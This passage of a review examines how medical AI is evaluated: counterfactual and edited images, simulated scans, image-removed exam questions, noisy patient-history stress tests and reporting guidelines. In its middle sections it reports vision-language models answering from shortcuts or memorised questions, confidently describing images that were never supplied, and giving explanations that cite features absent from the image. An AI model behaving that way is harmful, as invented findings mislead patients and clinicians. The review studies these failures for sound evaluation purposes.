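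The mammogram results were weaker. The counterfactual images nearly always predicted the right direction but underestimated the drop, especially for the Senograph 2000D scanner. Their average error there was 0.031, hardly better than the 0.033 for the gamma change. The simple alterations predicted almost no drop, so the counterfactual images, with a similar error, probably missed most of it. They did much better on the Clearview scanner, with an error of 0.003 compared with at least 0.013 for the simple alterations. On the Lorad scanner, all five simple alterations had slightly smaller errors than the counterfactual images.

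### What the generator had already seen

The generative model was trained on images from every scanner and both sexes, including those that were new to the classifiers, but its training data included no diagnoses and no test patients. This makes the method useful to a hospital that can obtain many images from a new scanner but few reliable diagnoses. The method cannot predict how a classifier will perform on a scanner that has just come onto the market.

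The simple alterations used no information about the new scanners, so the comparison partly measures how valuable that information is. The strength of these alterations was also fixed in advance, and other strengths might have agreed better or worse with the real changes. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of image classifiers can change with the strength of an alteration. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that no single strength is right for every alteration, dataset and model.

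The figures are also less certain than one would expect from the number of classifiers, because many share a network design and all those tested on the same change were given the same images. Stammel and colleagues therefore give no significance tests for the correlations. One of the matched real sets in the combined experiment had only 54 pneumonia cases, so the real change is uncertain too.

When the generator changes the scanner in an image, it may also change other things. If one machine stood in a hospital with sicker patients, the generator could learn to make patients look sicker whenever it switched to that machine. Matching the real images by age and pneumonia would not remove this difference from them either. The counterfactual test might then predict the real change well, but people could be misled about the cause. Stammel and colleagues make a similar point about recorded sex,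 which may come with differences in how staff took the images.

The method tests only attributes that someone has recorded and chosen to change. A good result for a new scanner doesn't show whether the model can handle other differences, such as a new hospital that usually images patients lying down.

### Adding and removing signs of disease

Other researchers edit the signs of disease in an image instead of the effects of the scanner. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) uses an image generator with two masks, one marking the area to edit and the other marking an area that must stay unchanged. The second mask helps because generators learn shortcuts too. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) with a chest drain, so a generator prompted to remove the pneumothorax may also remove the drain.

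The researchers edited the pneumothorax out of X-rays while leaving the drain unchanged. This produced over 600 images that showed a drain but no pneumothorax, compared with only 16 in the real test set. A classifier's accuracy was 93.3% on the real test set but 17.9% on the edited images, because it had learned to detect drains. In a similar test, a COVID-19 classifier's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 5.5%. All its positive training images had come from one source and all its negative ones from another, and it had learned to tell the sources apart.

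Pérez-García and colleagues had no matched real images to confirm these drops, so they tested a second classifier for each task, trained in a way less likely to produce the shortcut. The second pneumothorax classifier fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%, and the second COVID-19 classifier scored about the same on both sets. If the edits had ruined the images, these classifiers should have failed too. The check is imperfect because every edited image was supposed to be free of the disease, so a classifier inclined to answer "healthy" would do well. The edited sets are good evidence that the first classifiers relied on a shortcut, but the 17.9% score doesn't predict performance at any hospital, where drains without a pneumothorax may be rare.

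An edit can also introduce a finding that the researchers did not request. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, added one finding at a time to normal chest X-rays and gave them to four existing models. All four also raised their estimates for unrequested findings, which Cooke and colleagues interpret as shortcut learning. Two radiology readers judged 93% of the edited images realistic, but they also saw an unrequested enlarged heart in 35–50% of the images for most types of edit, and in 92% of those with added fluid in the lungs.

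A model that predicted an enlarged heart from such an image may have been right. That explanation is less plausible for hernias, which rarely appeared unless the researchers had requested them. The readers also saw no unedited images for comparison, so the 93% may be too high.

In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), two readers assessed 240 requested edits without knowing which method had produced each image. According to the paper, this assessment tests whether an edit follows the request and looks plausible. The assessment does not establish that the patient's body would have changed that way.

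Unrealistic generated images can also make a classifier look less accurate than it is. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), a classifier detected 98.8% of real melanomas but only 83% of generated ones. Some of the generated images may have lacked the signs of melanoma.

False alarms matter most when few models are faulty. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) presents a statistical test that uses generated images to check whether a feature such as sex affects a model's diagnosis. On artificial data, for which the researchers knew the right answer, the test rejected 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of models with almost no bias. If 10 of 100 models were biased and the other 90 had almost no bias, the test would reject about 10 biased models and about 20 of the others, so about two-thirds of the rejected models would have almost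 no bias.

### Generated patients for small groups

Generated images may also help with stratified evaluations, in which small groups give imprecise results. The expected squared error of a group's estimated score is roughly

bias² + σ²/n

where n is the number of images and σ² measures how much results vary from image to image. Real images from the right patients have no bias, but n may be tiny. A generator can make n as large as the tester likes, but the bias from its mistakes remains.

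*CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) reports this trade-off in chest X-rays. The study estimated one classifier's AUROC for 27 combinations of age, sex and race, first from generated images and then from a small real test set. It compared both estimates with results from a larger set of real images that neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on. For the nine rarest groups, the estimates from generated images had an average error of 0.023, compared with 0.074 for the small real test set. For the nine most common groups, the small real test set was more accurate, with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for the generated images.

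A related experiment on chest CT scans gave a similar result. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) ranked seven patient groups by classifier performance and got the same order from generated images as from a large real test set. The ranking from a small real test set had a rank correlation of only 0.61 with the ranking from the large one. This evidence is weaker because the generator had trained on some of the images in the large set. Given both experiments, testers would do best to use real images for common groups and treat generated ones as a provisional guide to rare groups.

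### Conditions with no example images

Physics can sometimes replace example images. Posselt, Avci and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation of acquisition shifts in T2 weighted fluid-attenuated inversion recovery magnetic resonance*, started from real brain scans and calculated how they would look with other scanner settings. For this type of scan, the signal from a tissue is

s = ρ · (1 − 2e^(−TI/T1) + e^(−(TR − TE_last)/T1)) · e^(−TE/T2)

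Here ρ, T1 and T2 are properties of the tissue, and the other quantities are timings that the operator sets. The researchers simulated 49 combinations of two timings, TE and TI, and tested two networks that outline multiple sclerosis lesions. Both networks did worse at low TE, where the lesions stood out less from the surrounding tissue.

Posselt and colleagues checked the simulation by scanning ten healthy volunteers with five combinations of settings. The simulated signal differed from the real one by up to 19% in the brain's grey and white matter. This suggests the images are somewhat realistic, but the volunteers had no lesions to outline, so the predicted loss of performance remains unconfirmed.

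Tests on simulated scans can miss a weakness. *Accuracy and Reliability of Automated Gray Matter Segmentation Pathways* compared programs that identify grey matter in brain scans, and only the tests on real scans revealed that one of them, FAST, was highly sensitive to image quality.

Research on everyday photographs offers larger comparisons between artificial and real changes. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. More accurate models tend to do better on any new test, so the researchers measured how far each model f exceeded the score its ordinary accuracy predicted:

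effective robustness = acc_new(f) − β(acc_ordinary(f))

The function β takes a model's ordinary accuracy and gives the accuracy on new images that is typical of models at that level. Effective robustness to artificial changes, such as noise and blur, at best weakly predicted effective robustness to real ones. A year later, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reported that some selections of artificial changes were much better predictors than others.

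Studies of driving have since found closer agreement, using models that label each pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.759 between models' average scores on 15 simple alterations and their scores in real bad weather or darkness. Artificial snow predicted performance in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted performance in real fog poorly (0.349), and changes in brightness predicted performance at night poorly (0.270).

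Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, used an image generator instead. They fine-tuned it only on ordinary street scenes, then used it to generate the same scenes at night, in rain, snow or fog, or in India. Across 40 models, the correlations between scores on generated and real images ranged from 0.71 to 0.86. Unlike Stammel and colleagues, they added no images of the target conditions, although the generator's original training data probably included many images of snow and darkness. Most medical scanners are probably less well represented in such data.

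Both driving studies correlated the models' scores themselves, so some of the agreement comes from good models doing well everywhere. To check how much, Loiseau and colleagues used scores on ordinary street scenes as the predictor instead. These did about as well as scores on the generated images for fog and India, but for night the correlation was more than twice as high with the generated images.

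## Medical exam questions with the images removed

Vision-language models accept pictures and text, and the best of them score highly on medical exam questions about X-rays, rashes and other images. A hospital might take such a score as evidence that a model can read the images. Researchers can check this by deleting the image and asking the same question again. If the answer depends on the image, a model without it should do no better than chance or point out that the image is missing.

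In 2025, a team at Microsoft Research built a series of tests on this idea. Most used picture questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), each with five possible answers. The team tested models including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the older GPT-4o.

### Accuracy without the image

The team began with 1,141 questions from another journal, *JAMA*. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%. Clinicians who rated the question sets judged that a reader could answer most JAMA questions from the text alone, so the high score without images is not a failure. They rated the NEJM questions as much more dependent on the images, but GPT-5 still answered 67.6% of 743 NEJM questions correctly without the images, compared with 80.9% with them.

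The team then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer properly without the image. The table gives each model's percentage accuracy on these questions, including in two tests where the team changed the answer options.

| Model | Image | No image | No image, options reordered | No image, new wrong options | Image, new wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3 | 37.7 | 32.0 | 20.0 | 90.9 |
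| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 37.1 | 33.1 | 17.1 | 92.6 |
| o3 | 61.7 | 37.7 | 31.4 | 20.0 | 89.1 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 33.7 | 33.7 | 17.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 84.0 |

Guessing would give 20%. With n questions and a true accuracy of p, the standard error of a score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of GPT-5's 37.7% is 3.7 percentage points, so the score is uncertain by about seven points either way. A model guessing at random would rarely score above 26%, so luck is unlikely to explain the results of the top four models. But without images, GPT-5 and o4-mini differ by only seven questions, or four points, and on tests of this size chance is a plausible explanation for any gap under about ten points.

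### Shortcuts, memorised questions and base rates

The Microsoft team attributes these scores to shortcuts in the text, which models can learn. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only language model on the public questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it beat the leading vision-language models, and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The original model came out a year before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have learned something about how the question-writers worked. A general-purpose model has not had this training, however, and may get its answers in another way.

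A model that answers correctly without the image may have memorised the question. The NEJM and JAMA questions come from published journals, and developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the dataset in the prompt made models significantly more accurate, which suggests that they had seen its questions or similar ones. Exams that are harder to obtain reduce this risk. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* used restricted exams and compared their dates with the models' reported training cut-offs. Two such checks found no sign of a large effect from direct exposure to the questions, although models could still have learned from paraphrases in study materials.

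A model can also beat chance by reasoning soundly, because the text can make some diagnoses more likely than others even when a reliable diagnosis requires the image. Suppose a question lists one common disease and four rare ones, and the common disease is the answer 40% of the time. A doctor who had to answer without the image would choose the common disease and score 40%. That would be a sensible use of base rates, provided the doctor said it was a guess.

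None of these explanations implies that the models ignore an image when they have one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell from an answer alone whether the model used the image, and relies on comparing answers with and without it. In the Microsoft test, the image raised the accuracy of the top four models by 24 to 30 points, far more than sampling error could explain. These results justify believing that the models got useful information from the images, but not that GPT-5's 66.3% measured its skill at reading them.

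Asadi and colleagues tried to measure how much of a score depends on the image. They tested newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six sets of questions about images and videos. Without the visual input, the models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy, but this figure includes lucky guesses. On the microscopy questions in MicroVQA, for example, GPT-5.1 scored 61.5% with images and 43.8% without, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. Guessing among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5.1 beat that by 41.5 points with images and 23.8 points without, so it kept 57% of its advantage over guessing.

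Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three test sets. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions by luck. Deleting these questions also leaves those on which the text tends to mislead the models. On what remained of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below the score expected from guessing. Such scores depend on how the testers selected the questions, as with the test sets that Bowman criticised. Asadi and colleagues warn against treating the scores as absolute measures and recommend using them only to compare the models used in the filtering.

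### Changing the answer options

If a model has memorised that the answer to a question is "B", reordering the options should reveal this. When the Microsoft team reordered the options in the questions without images, GPT-5's correct answers fell from 66 to 56, o3's fell by 11 and Gemini's by 7, while o4-mini's total did not change. The team interprets these drops as a sign that the models relied on the position or format of the answers.

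If the two versions are treated as separate samples, none of these three differences exceeds the sampling error of about ten points. That calculation is too cautious because the models answered the same 175 questions both times. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results, ignores every question with the same result in both versions and checks whether the others changed in one direction more often than expected by chance. If GPT-5 lost ten correct answers and gained none, the p-value is 0.002. If it lost 30 and gained 20, the p-value is 0.20. Both cases give the same totals, so readers cannot tell from them whether the order mattered.

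Answer position can explain only a small part of the result, because the top four models still scored between 31% and 34% after the reordering. In one example, GPT-5 chose the correct answer, dermatomyositis, without the image both when it was option B and after it was moved to option E, so the model was following the name of the disease rather than the letter.

Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. As the team replaced one, then two, three and four of them with plausible alternatives, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell steadily from 37.7% to 20%, the level expected from guessing. The sampling error for this comparison is about nine points, so the drop is real. The original wrong options had evidently helped the models. Perhaps a model recognised the whole set of options from a published question, or could tell which options the writers had added to mislead. Base rates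 could also explain the result if the new wrong options were more common diseases than the old ones.

With the image included, the same replacements raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The team suggests that models rely more on images when the textual clues weaken. A simpler explanation is that the journal had chosen wrong answers that look similar to the right one in an image, and the replacements were easier to rule out by looking.

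### Swapping the image

In another test, the team kept the question and its options but changed the correct answer by replacing the image with one showing a disease from the list of wrong answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, Gemini's from 80.8% to 47.5% and o4-mini's from 71.7% to 37.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. The percentages fit a test of 120 images, which would make the sampling error about 11 or 12 points. The three drops are larger than that, and GPT-4o's gain is smaller. Because several images shared each question, the effective sample may be smaller than 120.

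The team concludes that the leading models had learned to associate particular questions or images with their answers. But a model that always repeated the original answer would score zero, and GPT-5 got more than half of the new answers right. The new images may also have been harder to diagnose. The team found them with an image search and checked that each matched its label, whereas journal editors choose images that illustrate a disease well. Without doctors' scores on both sets, nobody can separate the two explanations.

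The wrong answers are better evidence, because a model that relies on memory should keep giving the original answer. In one example, the original image showed a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the team substituted an image of a cerebral aneurysm, all five models answered "Paget disease", which was neither the original answer nor the new one. They had reacted to the new image but misread it. In another example, GPT-5 correctly changed its answer for two substitute images but kept the original diagnosis for a third. Counting how often errors repeat the original answer would show which pattern is more common.

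Models can also score low because they read images poorly, even if they haven't memorised any answers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, ten models answered 88.4% of text questions about low back pain correctly but did poorly when diagnosing from images alone.

### Refusals and invented images

GPT-4o scored 3.4% without the image because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the safest response when a question requires a missing image, yet GPT-4o ranks last on accuracy. Other scoring rules would reverse the order. With one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for a refusal, GPT-5 would score 66 − 109 = −43, while a model that always refused would score 0. A model that always refuses is as useless as the constant predictor that passes every invariance test, so testers also have to count refusals when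 the image is present.

In the published examples, the prompt told the models to answer with one of the options, so a model could refuse to guess only by disobeying the prompt. The team also tried replacing one wrong option with "unknown", which let the models follow the instruction without guessing. Its examples label "unknown" as the right answer when there is no image, but the accuracy table apparently still counts the original diagnosis as correct. GPT-5's score in that table rose from 37.7% to 42.9%, about what we would expect if it never chose "unknown" and spread its choices over the other four options as before.

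The Microsoft team combined its results into an overall robustness score that treats refusals inconsistently. In the test on all the JAMA and NEJM questions, a model loses marks for every point of accuracy that it loses without the image. In the test on the 175 selected questions, the penalty is

max(0, A − 20)/80

where A is the percentage of correct answers without the image, so a model loses marks for staying above chance. GPT-4o gets a perfect mark on the 175 questions but the worst mark of the five models in the table for losing accuracy on the NEJM questions, probably because of the same refusals.

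Asadi and colleagues measured this behaviour by asking models 200 questions about images, supplying no images, and counting how often a model described the missing image without expressing any doubt. On average, the leading models did so more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add to exam questions, most did so 90–100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times for each kind. It named diseases more often than it called the image normal or declined to diagnose, and melanoma and heart attacks were among its common answers. If a patient's photograph fails to upload, an invented melanoma diagnosis could cause harm, even if the model scores well on exams.

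With the images removed, GPT-5.1 scored lower on three sets of questions when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt did not mention it. Makers of exam benchmarks often use the first kind of prompt to find and remove questions that can be answered without the image, so they may miss some.

Developers can train models to decline to answer when an image is blank or wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports applying one such method to ten models. Before training, the models gave unfounded answers to between 45% and 88% of questions with a blank or wrong image. After training, they did so for between 3% and 18%, and they completely stopped describing blank images. The remaining failures involved real images of the right kind that belonged to another question, and a test with deleted images would not detect these failures.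 The trained models also refused some questions that had the correct image.

### Explanations that do not match the answer

The Microsoft team also read the models' explanations and found that some correct answers came with descriptions of features that were not in the image. In other cases, a model misread the image at the start and built a detailed argument on the mistake. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced accuracy on the NEJM questions and on a set of radiology questions for every model except o4-mini, which gained two to five points.

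These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often. They are still a reason to be cautious about basing intrinsic trust on a model's explanations. The text-only model that Asadi and colleagues trained on chest X-ray questions also wrote explanations comparable to those in the dataset, although it had never processed an X-ray.

### Replacing the right answer

A similar test works for text-only questions. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA, a public set of medical exam questions, and replaced the right answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new answer was correct for 68 of them. The researchers argued that a model that reasons through the problem should do equally well on both versions.

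All six models did worse without the images. The two designed to reason at length before answering lost the fewest correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 to 57 and o3-mini from 65 to 54. The other four lost between 18 and 26, with Llama-3.3-70B falling from 55 to 29. Losses of 18 or more are too large to be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1's loss is much less certain, since in an exact paired test a net loss of six is significant only if no question changed from wrong to right. The bounds of the published confidence intervals are multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68, so they seem to come from a slightly different set of questions.

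Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as reliance on familiar patterns. That may be right, but the altered questions are also harder. To choose "none of the other answers", a model has to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment, while the original question only requires it to recognise the best one. Exam-takers may also have learned that this option is rarely correct. Giving doctors both versions would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

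The test cannot detect every kind of memorisation either. Because the new option replaces the right answer under the same letter, a model that had memorised only the letter would still be correct. Reordering the options would catch that model but could miss one that had memorised the wording.

### Noisy patient histories

Patients don't present symptoms in the tidy order that exam questions do. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* reviews stress tests for medical language models. About half of the studies added misleading information to a plausible clinical scenario, but only 58% reported involving experts.

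In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) had clinicians write 240 cases, 40 for each of six tests. Each case had a clean version and an altered one. Four of the tests added irrelevant details, everyday language, emotional language or a conflict between the patient's claims and the medical findings. The other two changed the order of events or the patient's background. The researchers tested seven models and used another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the answers. Its scores agreed well with those of two clinicians on a sample.

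The models seemed nearly equal on clean text. In one test, they found on average between 92.5% and 95.0% of the relevant facts. In another, five of the seven picked out the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. But when the first test included irrelevant details, scores on an index of how well the models extracted information ranged from 4.98 for GPT-5 to 0.64 for a small model with extra medical training.

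The scores were not equal on every test. The table below shows how many of the 40 cases each model got right when the patient's account conflicted with the findings.

| Model | Right, clean | Right, altered | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 | 29 | 9 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 38 | 2 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 34 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B, quantized | 38 | 37 | 2 | 1 |
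| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B, medical training | 28 | 20 | 14 | 6 |

Shen and colleagues summarise such results with a *flip rate*, the share of answers that were right on the clean version but wrong on the altered one. GPT-5's was 9/33, or 27%, and DeepSeek's was 2/34, or 6%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 runs from about 15% to 44%. The flip rate ignores answers that changed from wrong to right. GPT-5 had five of these, so its net loss was only four, and a paired test gives a p-value of 0.42. Shen and colleagues suggest that training for agreeableness makes GPT-5 defer to patients, but they did not test this explanation.

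They also conclude that medical training makes a model less safe, because the flip rate rose from 27% in Qwen3-8B to 50% in the version with that training. The difference falls just short of conventional significance in a simple comparison. The comparison also includes only one medically trained version, and another random seed might have given a different result, as the retraining experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed.

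The index of extracted information is harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues define it as

recall × purity / log₁₀(tokens + 1)

Recall is the share of relevant facts that the model mentioned, purity is the share of its stated facts that were relevant, and tokens measure the length of its answer. Recall and purity cannot exceed 1, and even a one-token answer makes the denominator 0.30, so the index cannot exceed 3.3. Yet several reported averages are above 4. Unstated scaling may explain this, in which case comparisons between models could still be valid, but readers cannot calculate recall or purity from the published values.

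Their fairness index also has a problem, because their example of a changed background changes the symptoms too. A 45-year-old male engineer has crushing chest pain, while his supposed counterpart, a 68-year-old female cleaner, mostly complains of itchy feet and says that her chest felt "a bit tight". A model that responds differently to the two may be reacting to the symptoms rather than to the patient's sex, age or job.

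### A model that rarely changed its answers

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with less precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware, and the study's quantized version of Qwen3-32B used only four bits per weight. Its flip rate was just 3% when patients described urgent symptoms in everyday language and 5% when their accounts conflicted with the findings. But its index of extracted information was far below those of the leading models, at 1.06 with irrelevant details and 0.41 with emotional language. Shen and colleagues argue that the model seemed stable only because it took in too little of the text for the changes to affect it. They compare this to advanced cirrhosis, in which a blood test can look normal because few liver cells remain to release the enzymes it measures.

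Such a failure is possible, but a model that took in almost nothing should often be wrong. This one was right on 37 of the 40 altered cases with conflicting accounts and 39 of the 40 in everyday language. Only DeepSeek did better on the conflicting accounts, by one case. The quantized model may instead be poor at listing facts but good at judging which one matters.

One defense of the original interpretation is that a model might do well by always claiming to have found a contradiction. The clean and altered versions of the published example both contain one. This strategy could work if the same is true of all 40 cases and the scoring did not require the model to identify the contradiction correctly. Adding cases in which the patient's account fits the findings would expose a model that does this.

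The study cannot show that quantization caused the low index either. Shen and colleagues compared the quantized model with Qwen3-Max, which they call its full-precision counterpart but which is a different and larger model. They did not test Qwen3-32B at full precision. The quantized model's index was already only 2.67, about half of GPT-5's, on the clean versions of the cases, before irrelevant details were added.

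## Evidence standards for medical AI

Researchers chose to run the medical stress tests described so far. The rules of journals and regulators determine whether developers must run such tests before doctors use a model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls stress tests a growing part of medicine's standards of evidence and states that some reporting standards for medical AI require shifted evaluations. For both claims it cites TRIPOD, CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, which are reporting guidelines that list what researchers should include when they publish a study or plan a trial.

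If a guideline only requires researchers to describe the tests they ran, those who never checked a model's performance on darker skin can still comply fully.

### TRIPOD and external validation

*Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (Collins, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) presented TRIPOD, a 22-item checklist for papers on models that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. Such papers often left out basic information, and a review of 71 from leading medical journals had found the reporting overwhelmingly poor.

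Collins and colleagues distinguish internal validation, which reuses the patients in the original study, from external validation on new patients, who may come from a later period, another country or a different kind of care. In a shifted evaluation of this kind, researchers might develop a model on hospital patients and test it on people visiting a family doctor, or develop it on adults and test it on children.

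The paper strongly recommends external validation, but the checklist does not require it. Researchers who only develop a model can comply by describing their internal validation. Those who test a model on new patients must identify how the setting, patients and measurements differ from the original ones, and discuss the results in light of the model's earlier performance. This helps readers judge whether a drop in accuracy comes from, say, a new camera or from different patients.

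The 2015 checklist does not require researchers to report performance by subgroup or an analysis of errors. For inputs, they only have to say how they measured them and handled missing data. Collins and colleagues state that their recommendations "do not prescribe how to develop or validate a prediction model".

### CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI

The other two guidelines concern clinical trials, which typically assign patients at random to care with or without an AI system and compare the results. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presented CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general guideline for trial reports. *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) presented SPIRIT-AI, which adds 15 items to the guideline for protocols, the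 plans researchers write before a trial. The same group of experts developed both, and an item needed 80% of the votes at their final meeting to be included.

Both guidelines cover poor inputs in more detail than TRIPOD. Researchers have to state any minimum requirements for the data, such as image resolution, and explain what happened when an image did not meet them. They do not have to test the model on such images. In one example, a patient qualifies for a trial but has a CT scan too poor for the AI system. The researchers may exclude that patient as long as they report the rule, but their trial then provides no evidence about people with poor scans.

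CONSORT-AI requires researchers to report any analysis of the system's errors, and adds: "If no such analysis was planned or done, justify why not." SPIRIT-AI has a matching item for trial plans. Researchers can therefore comply without analysing errors if they give a reason.

The experts knew that a change too small for a person to see can alter an AI system's diagnosis, the weakness that adversarial searches exploit. They responded with the items on error analysis and a SPIRIT-AI item on existing evidence, but did not require anyone to test a system on altered scans. The item on existing evidence requires a protocol to describe earlier validation of the system "or lack thereof", so the protocol for a system with no external validation can comply by stating that there was none.

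Neither guideline added an item on subgroups. The general guideline for trial reports already has an item for the results of any subgroup analyses, and Liu and colleagues say investigators should be encouraged to compare error rates between groups.

None of the three documents therefore requires a shifted evaluation, contrary to the claim that some do. The broader claim about standards of evidence is true only in that medical researchers are expected to describe certain tests if they run them.

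### Newer guidelines

Later guidelines have moved somewhat closer to requiring tests. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) replaced the 2015 checklist with one that also covers machine learning. Researchers now have to report performance, with confidence intervals, "including for any key subgroups". They must calculate these figures to report them, so this item comes close to requiring a stratified evaluation. But researchers decide which subgroups are key, and they may declare an item irrelevant to their study. They have to report differences in performance between hospitals only if they examined them.

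*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) updated the guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. Its item on error analysis, bias and fairness applies only "if undertaken", so it is weaker than the CONSORT-AI item, which requires a reason when there is no error analysis. One research team left this item blank when it filled in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* for its own study, which is acceptable if the team did no such analysis.

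*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate checklist for language models. Researchers have to give the dates of the oldest and newest text in both the training and the test data, which helps readers judge whether a model could have memorised exam questions. They also have to report the prompts and settings they used and, for tasks such as summarising records, the kinds of errors the model made. The item on performance does not mention subgroups. No item calls for adding irrelevant details to a patient's history or removing an image that a question depends on.

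The table summarises what researchers have to do under each guideline.

| Guideline | Performance by subgroup | External validation | Poor or missing inputs | Error analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD (2015) | No item | Describe if done | Describe handling of missing data | No item |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Report if done | No item | Describe handling | Report, or explain absence |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | Describe any plans | Describe, or say there was none | Describe planned handling | Describe plans, or explain absence |
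| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Report for key subgroups | Describe if done | Describe handling, in the study and in later use | No item |
| TRIPOD-LLM (2025) | No item | Compare patients with those in the development data, in some studies | Describe handling, in later use if applicable | Report for some tasks |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Report if done | Describe if done | Describe handling of missing data | Report if done |

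### Representative data and designed inputs

Reporting guidelines do not rate the quality of a study, but reviewers can do so with *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a set of 34 questions. Sixteen concern how researchers built a model and 18 how they evaluated it. Reviewers use the evaluation questions to judge the risk of bias, the risk that a study systematically overestimates or underestimates the model's performance in the patients it is meant for.

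One question is whether the choice of participants led to "a representative dataset". The question suits an estimate of average accuracy but not a stress test. A reviewer who applied it literally to the earlier test, in which a tester pasted rulers into skin photographs, would have to answer no, because the images are deliberately unrepresentative.

Conversely, a study of the classifier that labelled every lesion photographed with a ruler "malignant" could do well on every PROBAST+AI question about evaluation if its data matched the clinic's, yet its readers would not learn that the classifier relied on the ruler. Jacovi and colleagues require of a trustworthy evaluation that its data match future use and that incapable models would fail it. PROBAST+AI checks the first condition but not the second.

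None of the tool's 34 questions explicitly asks whether the researchers reported performance by subgroup, although Moons and colleagues say that the tool addresses fairness throughout.

They also compare developing a model to manufacturing a drug, because both happen once and can be followed by many evaluations. The comparison fits a fixed model better than one that its developers keep retraining. CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI partly address this by requiring researchers to state which version they tested. Neither guideline covers systems that keep learning during use, because in 2020 the experts knew of no concrete examples in healthcare.

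### Compliance

Liu and colleagues searched the main US trial registry in 2019 and found 316 trials of AI systems, only seven of which had published results. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* (2024) reviewed 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline appeared. The median trial met 90% of the guideline's requirements, although researchers reported using it in only ten trials and only three of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. The guideline may therefore have contributed little to the high figure.

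The figure also measures reporting rather than testing, so a trial with no error analysis gets credit for that item if it explains why it did none. The algorithm's version was among the details that trials most consistently omitted. Without it, a hospital cannot tell whether an earlier stress test was run on the same model the trial used.

Studies of language models seem to report less. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* used TRIPOD-LLM to assess 23 studies of models for kidney medicine. Many omitted details of the prompts, and few discussed fairness, bias or how doctors would use the model. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* describes the methods and reporting of language model studies in radiology as highly variable.

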